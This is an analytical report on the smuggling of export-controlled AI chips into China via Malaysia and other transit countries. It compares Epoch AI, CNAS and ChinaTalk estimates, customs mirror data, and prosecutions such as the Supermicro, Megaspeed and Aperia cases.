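Trade figures also support the general direction. In late 2025, the United States imported more from Taiwan than from China for the first time in decades, and Tom's Hardware's *US imports from Taiwan now exceed imports from China* attributes the change to AI servers. A study by Allianz Trade, a credit insurer, found a sharp rise in American imports of AI-related goods, but it defines that category so broadly that it mostly covers the electronics trade. Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* puts world exports in the category at $3.8 trillion in 2025, nearly 18 times Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026.

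Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to the Taiwanese customs data in SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025). Monthly imports rose from $627 million in February to $2.74 billion in April. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, compared the $5.33 billion imported from February to April with Nvidia's worldwide sales of roughly $43 billion in about the same quarter, a ratio of about 12%.

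That is a large amount for one country, given that Nvidia attributes only 2% of its fiscal 2026 revenue to all customers based outside the United States, Taiwan and China. But it does not show Malaysia's share of the world's AI chips, because it covers one very busy quarter, may include more than Nvidia's own price, and does not subtract what Malaysia re-exported. BIS has good reason to ask where those shipments went, and would need delivery records and inspections to determine whether they stayed in Malaysia.

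### Owners, locations and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the five. Epoch AI made these estimates by dividing total chip sales among owners, using company disclosures, capital spending, analysts' figures and its own study of large data centres.

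| Epoch AI estimate | What it measures | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Chip Imports, since 2022 | Where chips ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| GPU clusters, May 2025 | Where known clusters are | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| AI Chip Owners, end of 2025 | Who owns the chips | 71% (five companies only) | just over 5% | about 24%, including other American owners |

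The 71% and the 72% are close by coincidence. The five companies run data centres on several continents, so some of their chips are in the 28% outside the United States. Other American companies, such as xAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, also own chips in the United States. Subtracting one percentage from the other would not show how many American-owned chips are abroad.

A cloud company may build abroad to be near its customers, to comply with a law that keeps certain data in the country, or to get electricity sooner, but it still owns the chips and its headquarters stays where it was. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) distinguish between where companies are headquartered and where activity takes place across the whole AI supply chain. They link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine kinds of activity, but find only one on Swiss territory. They link Vietnamese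 companies to one kind of activity and find four in Vietnam. They caution that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location proves that a government controls the activity.

Ownership and location matter to enforcement for different reasons. BIS can ask a chip's owner for records, and an American company is much easier to compel than a foreign one. To enter the building where the chip is, American officials need permission from the local government. Records on Microsoft's chips in Malaysia would be easy to get, but if a small Malaysian reseller owns the server, both getting records and inspecting the site are harder.

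The difference between China's 5% share in the ownership data and its 10% share in the import data also has several possible causes. The ownership estimate includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers bought openly. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips, about 3% of the world total, brings it to a little over 8%. Chips from smaller Chinese designers, foreign-owned machines in China and estimation error could account for the rest. If so, the import data may already include many of the smuggled chips.

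Neither database covers who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) points out that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes another dataset, which estimates use from financial filings, analysts' figures and developers' disclosures about electrical power. It covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, which are all American companies or parts of them, so it does not measure how much capacity Chinese firms rent abroad.

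A chip's owner, location and user can all be in different countries, as the Singaporean company Megaspeed illustrates. According to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026), Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It put servers in data centres in South-East Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China, which Megaspeed denies. For the servers that stayed where Megaspeed installed them, accurate customs records would show Malaysia or a neighbouring country as the destination, and an ownership register would show a Singaporean owner. Only the rental contracts or the data centre's logs would show that Alibaba was a user.

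## How much is diverted to China, and how is it estimated?

Smuggled chips leave few public records, so every published total is a model-based estimate. The most detailed model, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate includes only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

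At the median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the AI computing power in China, with a range of about 19% to 57%. These shares are based on Epoch AI's figures, by which China had obtained very roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own factories.

A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain outside China and then be sold to a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimates the flow at each of these points separately and combines the two estimates.

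### Adding up the alleged diversions

Epoch AI lists twelve alleged diversions, drawn from indictments and investigative journalism. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for 89% of that computing power. In the Supermicro case (141,000 H100-equivalents), American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company. The other case involves Megaspeed (111,000), the Singaporean company that rented servers to Alibaba.

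Both of the large figures are estimates rather than counts of chips seen in China. The Supermicro indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, but it also alleges that most of the front company's orders went there. Epoch AI therefore allows for anything between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 reported imports at the company's sites, and the Megaspeed figure is the remaining 50,000. Those could have been in a warehouse that nobody had visited, so Epoch AI allows for anything from none to all of them having gone to China.

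Epoch AI then corrects for false or exaggerated allegations, which make the tally too high, and for smuggling that never comes to light, which makes it too low. In simplified form:

amount smuggled = alleged amount × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling detected

The central values are 80% for accuracy and about 25% for detection. With the two large cases at the middle of their ranges, the alleged amount is about 190,000 H100-equivalents, so the formula gives

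190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each input. Its median estimate for this method is about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that range comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. In the simplified formula, a rate of 10% gives about 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. One of Epoch AI's footnotes lists the upper end as 60% instead, which would give about 250,000.

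Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI draws on research into tax evasion (25% detected) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling resembles these crimes more than drug trafficking, and that catching one repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments. This is a fair reason to reject a very low rate, but it isn't enough to determine whether the rate is 15% or 40%. The simplified formula gives about 1 million at 15% and 380,000 at 40%.

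The true total could be higher or lower than the tally of almost 300,000. The tally leaves out smuggling that no journalist or investigator has found, but courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations it includes, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is higher, because it thinks undetected smuggling far outweighs any exaggeration. However, the method's range extends down to 180,000.

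Evidence since April 2026 is mixed on whether Megaspeed's chips belong in the tally. Grunewald reports that Nvidia visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips. Excluding the company from the simplified calculation lowers the result by about 30%, to roughly 430,000.

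In the other development, two people who know a Megaspeed executive told The Information, a technology news site, that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. That is more chips than Epoch AI's whole tally. Their account is weaker evidence than an indictment, and Grunewald cautions that some of these chips may be the same ones that Megaspeed bought.

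### Working back from the Chinese market

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors and contacted 25 of them. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips and spoke to 11 of them. Epoch AI's resale method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass the dealers.

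The ranges for 2024 come from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper assumes that between 38 and 150 sellers each move between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Because these ranges are so wide, the estimate uses their geometric means, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI's central assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000.

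The number of sellers has a reasonable basis in the reporting, but sales per seller are close to guesswork. Grunewald and Fist calculate from press reports that the average seller sold about 200 chips a year, which they use as the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would sell only 15,000 chips, about an eighth of the midpoint figure. The rest of their range assumes much higher sales because reporters also found single deals for 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. One large dealer can outsell dozens of small ones, so the total depends mainly on the number of large dealers, which nobody has counted.

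For 2025, Epoch AI widens its estimate of the number of sellers to between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists were counting them. For April to July, when Washington blocked the H20, it also raises its highest plausible volume for a single seller to a rate of 40,000 chips a year. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in that period, and that one dealer handled about $400 million. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

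Online listings are a rough check on whether such quantities are plausible. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese platforms and found 57 listings for banned servers and 75 for individual chip cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implies

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 chips

in December 2024. The authors call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and the largest deals are unlikely to appear on a public website at all.

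### Blending the two results

Epoch AI averages random draws from the two models and gives more weight to the diversion model, because indictments contain specific quantities. Its final median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure, because both models have long upper tails and averaging them pulls the median up.

Averaging also narrows the range. The lower end of the blended estimate, 290,000, is above the lower end of either model (180,000 and 230,000), because two independent models would rarely both come out very low. These models aren't fully independent, though. Five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and both models rely on a handful of newspaper investigations. If those investigations exaggerated the trade, both models would be too high. The published range is therefore probably too narrow, especially at the bottom.

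### Why the medians do not show a trend

In the main earlier estimate, published by CNAS, Grunewald and Fist put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is almost five times that median, but the difference doesn't measure growth over a year, because the CNAS figure counts chips smuggled in 2024 alone, while Epoch AI's measures computing power over all years to the end of 2025.

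Epoch AI has converted the estimates to common units. The table adds a third estimate, from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Each cell gives the median and the 90% range, in thousands.

| Year and unit | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136 (17–772) | No separate estimate | 169 (66–440) |
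| 2025, chips | No estimate | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103 (13–599) | No separate estimate | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | No estimate | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |

Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024, the only year both sources cover, is about a quarter higher than CNAS's. That difference is small given the width of the ranges. The difference in computing power is larger because the two estimates assume different mixes of chip models. Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s. The CNAS figure implies about 67%, with the rest being A100s, an older model with roughly a third of the H100's arithmetic power.

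The CNAS model also gives little weight to the kind of scheme that now dominates the known cases, in which a single company places very large orders, as Supermicro and Megaspeed allegedly involved. The model combines two routes. In the first, many shell companies each buy modest quantities from resellers. In the second, cloud companies act as fronts and buy in bulk from server makers or Nvidia. Grunewald and Fist put a 75% chance on only the shell-company route having mattered in 2024, and a 20% chance on both. On the other hand, they warn that they looked harder at how smuggling could succeed than at how it could fail, which would make their estimate too high.

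ChinaTalk estimates total smuggling at 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. That is about a quarter of the computing power it counts inside China, while Epoch AI estimates a third. ChinaTalk's model is very sensitive to single cases. Adding the Supermicro case after news of the charges raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk uses the CNAS median for 2024 and adds its own figure for 2025, and Epoch AI's resale model takes its 2024 ranges from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS assumptions about dealers would affect all three. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power, including rented chips, has a more independent check. A colleague estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models and got almost the same number, 2.8 million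 H100-equivalents. This supports the total but does not show how much of it was smuggled.

Comparing years within one model is safer. Epoch AI's medians rise by about two-thirds in chips from 2024 to 2025, and threefold in computing power because smugglers moved on to Blackwell chips. The ranges for the two years still overlap heavily. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for 2024 are not evidence of growth during that year, because it divided the annual total in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier. None of the three estimates covers 2026.

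### The gap between Malaysian and Chinese customs records

Analysts can look for smuggling in customs data without relying on dealers, leaks or prosecutors. When goods go from one country to another, the first should record an export and the second an import. Analysts look for differences between these paired records, which they call *mirror data*.

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, leaving a gap of $3.2 billion. Juniewicz describes the pattern as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which is a weaker claim than attributing it to smuggling.

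Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. An exporter in Malaysia would want to conceal the servers from Malaysian and American officials, but the Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by buying them and so has little reason to misdeclare them.

Differences in valuation are the easiest of the innocent explanations to test. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not. If that added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion. The difference would be larger if the exporter declared the manufacturer's price and the importer declared a resale price, which Epoch AI puts at one and a half to two times as high for smuggled chips. Doubling the Malaysian figure would still leave $2.6 billion unexplained.

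Country-of-origin rules are a more serious difficulty. China's customs statistics list imports by the country where the goods were made, whereas an exporting country records where it believes they are going. If one of Malaysia's server factories sold ordinary servers to a distributor in Singapore, which resold them to China, Malaysia would record exports to Singapore and China would record imports from Malaysia. China's recorded imports from Malaysia would then exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China, even though nobody had smuggled anything.

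The same rule also complicates the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan and moved through Malaysia should appear in Chinese statistics as Taiwanese. It would add to the gap only if someone had declared a Malaysian origin or assembled the server in Malaysia. Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong would provide a useful test. If they are too small to supply the missing $3.2 billion, lawful trade through those hubs cannot explain the gap.

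Misclassification could also explain some of the missing value. A server without all its components might count as computer parts in Malaysia and as a server in China, in which case the missing value would appear in Malaysia's exports of parts. But smugglers also use false labels. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers declared as computer components, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). Finding the missing billions under another code would therefore show how the servers left Malaysia, but not whether the label was an honest mistake.

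Those 72 servers were in the airport's free trade zone, which suggests another possible cause. Countries often exclude goods that only pass through such a zone from their ordinary export statistics, so either lawful cargo or controlled chips could create a gap.

Prices could help distinguish between these explanations. The seized servers were worth about $180,000 each, and similar values per machine in the Chinese records would suggest that most of the money was for AI servers. Those shipments might still have been legal, since Nvidia was allowed to sell the H20 to China for much of the period.

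On present evidence, the $3.2 billion gap is a good reason to suspect large-scale diversion through Malaysia, but it is a poor measure of its size. If the whole gap was AI servers at about $50,000 per chip, it would represent 64,000 chips, or 32,000 if the Chinese values were resale prices at twice that level. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling over the same two years is 466,000 chips. Even on these assumptions, the gap would account for only 7% to 14% of that total, so most of the smuggling Epoch AI estimates must have left some other trace in the customs data, or no trace at all.

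Shipments through Hong Kong could be part of the answer. According to Grunewald and Fist, traders told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers or Nvidia processors to Hong Kong before taking them across the border to Shenzhen. Malaysia would record such a shipment, if at all, as an export to Hong Kong. A comparison limited to Malaysia and mainland China can therefore miss it or count only its arrival in mainland China.

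### Evidence for other countries

No one appears to have published the same test for Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam, Taiwan or the United Arab Emirates, so Malaysia's gap cannot show that more chips are diverted through Malaysia than through its neighbours. A comparison would need the gap for each country and the gap for goods that nobody has reason to smuggle, because some pairs of customs services record different figures for everything their countries trade.

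The nearest substitute is a count of individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a per cent of the Malaysia–China gap. C4ADS considers its total almost certainly too low, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and would miss servers that a smuggler had labelled as electrical parts. The search is better evidence that chips pass through Vietnam and India than of how many do.

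Records from only one side of a trade, such as those showing a surge in Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia in early 2025, are harder to interpret. According to Tom's Hardware, buyers were stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule, a since-rescinded US rule that would have sorted all countries into three tiers. The surge therefore shows only that more chips were available to divert.

### What Nvidia and governments reply

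In early December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that the company's chips had been diverted to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026). Nvidia had disputed this for years, and Huang had maintained that there was no evidence of diversion. His acknowledgment settles whether diversion happens, but several days later EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reported that the scale was still unknown after his testimony to Congress.

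Nvidia has also said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". In June 2026 its regional chief for Latin America denied that smugglers were using the region and said that the company screens out suspicious bulk orders from unfamiliar countries (Patrick, 2026, *Nvidia denies Latin America role in China chip smuggling*). Such screening may stop a new shell company that orders thousands of chips, but it would do less against an established customer or a buyer several resales away. Brokers can also prepare for inspections. In the "William" case in Epoch AI's tally, the order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia, and the broker had rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips until the inspection was over.

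Malaysian officials acknowledge that smugglers use the country's territory. After the June seizure of AI chips worth S$16.7 million, a customs official said the shippers had listed Malaysia as a transit destination to get round restrictions (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October, officers intercepted servers worth $12.2 million that had been declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Malaysia had introduced permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. In November 2026, its government said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026).

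The two seizures were worth about $25 million in total, while the customs gap averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024–25. The difference could mean that officers catch very little, that the new permits have deterred most smugglers, or that much of the gap did not come from smuggling.

In a letter to the commerce secretary, US Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion" and credited its officials with starting to crack down. The letter contains no estimate of how much is diverted. ChinaTalk's writer hopes that the US government has a credible secret estimate.

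## What routes do the known cases reveal?

Court papers and official statements about smuggling cases give more information about routes than about quantities. Ten cases have enough detail to trace at least part of a route, but nearly all are unproven. One defendant had pleaded guilty by early 2026, and the rest of the evidence consists of charges, open investigations and press reports.

In most of the cases, a seller, an inspector or a customs officer also had a chance to confirm who would receive the chips. Some of these checks failed, while others stopped a shipment or exposed a scheme.

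### Servers sold from the United States

The indictment involving the largest sum so far concerns Supermicro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send its servers to China without a licence: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors did not name the company, but Fortune (2026) identified it and reported that it was not accused of wrongdoing. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang was a fugitive when the charges became public.

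The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own site in Taiwan. The servers then went to a company in South-East Asia, and from there to China. That company bought the $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, including the $510 million that prosecutors specifically trace to China.

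Supermicro's compliance staff had to approve the sales, the company audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department arranged an inspection. Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived the compliance staff and tried to deceive the government inspectors, but their announcement does not give the result of the inspection. The audit came about three months after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China. American export filings may not have helped, since a filing for the first leg could truthfully name Supermicro's site in Taiwan as the destination.

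Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, apparently involved a shorter route. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a network that allegedly exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of chips to mainland China and Hong Kong through warehouses in the United States. The paperwork named customers in the United States or elsewhere, including Taiwan and Thailand, but this does not show that any chips went to Taiwan or Thailand. The sellers' screening of their customers failed. The heads of two American technology companies face charges, and a third defendant, who received more than $50 million in transfers originating in China, has pleaded guilty.

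A Florida case from November 2025 involves a longer alleged route but far fewer chips. Prosecutors charged four people with using Janford Realtor, a property company, to buy chips and send them to China through Thailand and Malaysia. According to Gerut, 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two other shipments: ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and 50 H200s. A property company buying AI chips might reasonably have made a seller suspicious.

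BIS found a problem earlier in the case of ALX Solutions, a Californian company that failed an end-use check in Singapore. In August 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with using the company to send chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. ALX allegedly received about $1 million from one company in China and other payments from the mainland and Hong Kong. The end-use check worked as intended, but the alleged shipments took place over almost three years.

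In another case, court papers accuse Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English of planning to buy servers for China in the name of Thai customers. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. Gerut reports that a company's compliance controls stopped the purchase and that a later order for 500 servers also fell through. Authorities took the three into custody in March 2026, and as of May prosecutors had until June to decide on formal charges. If the allegations are true, the three men expected a Thai buyer to look believable, but the case does not show that chips passed through Thailand.

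By 17 November 2026, prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The five American cases above involve 15 people. If those cases are among the six investigations, they make up most of the department's public caseload.

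### Several routes out of Taiwan

Taiwanese prosecutors brought their own case on 24 August 2026. They charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two former Supermicro employees, with illegally exporting servers that contained Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives the prosecutors' count of 74 servers that reached mainland China:

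| Route from Taiwan | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 | 68% |
| Directly to mainland China | 16 | 22% |
| Through Japan and Hong Kong | 8 | 11% |

A further 56 servers never left Taiwan because the attempt to export them failed.

The prosecutors say that company staff had to visit any customer that bought more than eight such servers, and that the Nvidia manager was the "key figure" who authorised the chips' release. If they are right, the check depended on someone who was part of the scheme, and stricter paperwork for the customer might have made little difference.

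This case best shows how replaceable a transit country can be. The same alleged scheme used Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong, and for 16 servers it used no third country. Japan is a close American ally, and few lists of smuggling risks would put it near the top. An inspector who saw only the eight servers sent to Japan would have had a very different idea of the route from one who saw only the 50 sent to Indonesia.

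### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors have charged people with lying to suppliers. The main accusation, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), is that three officers of the Aperia group of Singaporean companies lied to Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. They allegedly said that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly made false statements to Supermicro on behalf of another company. Chambers and Partners' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* puts the value of the exports at more than $390 million.

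The suppliers tried to establish who would use the machines, but that check failed. The investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers leaving for Malaysia. In March 2025 Singapore's law minister said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that investigators were trying to find out whether they had moved on (Fortune, 2025). Prosecutors can win the fraud case by proving that the defendants lied about the end user, even if they never show that any server reached China.

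In November 2026 the police charged a fifth person and two more companies over 917 servers, bringing the total charged to five people and six companies. The two companies bought the servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The police say the fifth defendant had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud, which makes this a money-laundering case.

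Boult (2026), in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, values the 917 servers at more than $100 million. If the total is close to that, the average server cost about $109,000, roughly a quarter of the price of a recent machine with eight AI chips. Some of the servers may have had older chips or fewer of them, so multiplying 917 by eight would probably overstate the number of advanced chips.

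Megaspeed, the cloud company that rented servers to Alibaba, came under investigation in Singapore at the same time. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) dates the inquiry, which covered several companies, to February 2025. The servers under investigation had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singaporean market, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere other than the declared destination.

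The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company. Singapore's government says it learned of the US interest only on 24 June 2025, when agents from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and Singaporean police interviewed Alice Huang, then the company's chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The US statement does not give the result of the check, but the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

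In February 2026 Singaporean police concluded they had too little evidence to show that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information, and the authorities barred her from returning. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that the investigation into the company would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

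*Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, imported servers for its own use in data centres it rented in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade ministry had sent officials on routine visits to those data centres. In November 2026 the ministry said it had never cleared either company and was working with customs officers to establish whether the companies had re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). A visit can confirm that servers are present that day, but showing that none have left requires checking a full inventory against import records.

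On 23 November BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The reason given in the rule was a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). BIS did not say that diversion had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and neither country had announced charges against it by 6 December 2026.

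ChinaTechNews's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang, and that the board reinstated him hours before the Entity List announcement. The episode had made Megaspeed a political issue in Washington by the time BIS's new licensing rule took effect on 19 November.

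The Aperia and Megaspeed cases may also overlap. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Li Ming, the fourth defendant in the Singapore fraud case, helped build a network that supplied computing capacity to Chinese customers. If both cases involve the same servers, adding the cases together would count those servers twice.

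Malaysia has also intercepted shipments itself. On 15 October 2026, its customs officers stopped a $12.2 million shipment of 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport. The servers were worth about $407,000 each, close to the price of a recent eight-chip server. Fortune reported that the head of customs at the airport linked the shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including the one involving 72 servers seized in June. A Malaysian firm that handled the shipment was helping with the investigation, and officials had announced no charges. Officials said only that the servers came from one Asian country and were going to another, so even in this case the Chinese destination is an inference.

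### From India to Russia

Chips also reach Russia, which is under a US arms embargo too. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, based on trade records, that an Indian pharmaceutical company had exported 1,111 Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia between April and August of that year. The records also showed such servers arriving in India from Malaysia. The servers were worth about $270,000 each on average, the release price of eight H100s. That price is consistent with a server full of AI chips, but it does not confirm what was inside.

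BIS did not generally require a licence for sales of AI chips to Indian buyers in 2024. The servers could therefore have been legal in both Malaysia and India, and the breach could have begun only when they left for Russia. Any check the original seller made on its customer evidently did not prevent the resale. The accusation comes from a press report rather than a court, and the records show what the exporter declared.

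### The cases by country

In the table below, the country of first sale is the seller's country, or the first buyer's country if officials have not identified the seller. "On paper" means the documents named a country but nobody has shown that chips went there.

| Case | First sale | Transit country | Type of firm | Size | Status by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | United States | Taiwan, then an unnamed South-East Asian country | Server maker's staff, a broker and a corporate buyer | $2.5bn bought; at least $510m allegedly diverted | Three people charged |
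| Operation Gatekeeper | United States | Taiwan and Thailand, on paper | Technology companies | At least $160m, including attempts | One guilty plea; others charged |
| Janford Realtor | United States | Thailand, Malaysia | Property company | 400 chips, plus two blocked shipments | Four people charged |
| ALX Solutions | United States | Singapore, Malaysia | Small exporter and freight forwarders | At least $1m in payments | Two people charged |
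| Zheng, Kelly and English | United States | Thailand, on paper | Brokers | $170m order, never completed | Accused in court papers |
| Taiwanese B300 case | Taiwan | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; or none | Staff of a chipmaker and a server maker, and others | 74 servers | Nine people charged |
| Aperia and linked companies | Singapore | Malaysia | Server buyers and resellers | More than $390m | Five people and six companies charged |
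| Megaspeed | Singapore | Malaysia | Cloud company | At least $4.6bn imported; amount diverted, if any, unknown | Under investigation |
| Kuala Lumpur airport | Not disclosed | Malaysia | Local firm that handled the shipment | 30 servers, $12.2m | Seized; under investigation |
| Dell servers to Russia | India | Malaysia, India | Pharmaceutical company | 1,111 servers, about $300m | Press report |

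Malaysia appears in six of the ten cases, the United States in five, and Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan in three each. Thailand appears only on paper in two of its three cases, and Taiwan in one of its three. If the Aperia and Megaspeed cases are one case, Malaysia's count falls to five out of nine and Singapore's to two.

In the known cases, Malaysia is always a place that chips allegedly passed through or were supposed to stay in, while the first sale always took place in the United States. American sellers, or Americans buying from them, therefore had an early chance to stop the scheme. At least six of the cases depended on a seller's check of who would use the machines, including the failed order for Thailand, where the check worked.

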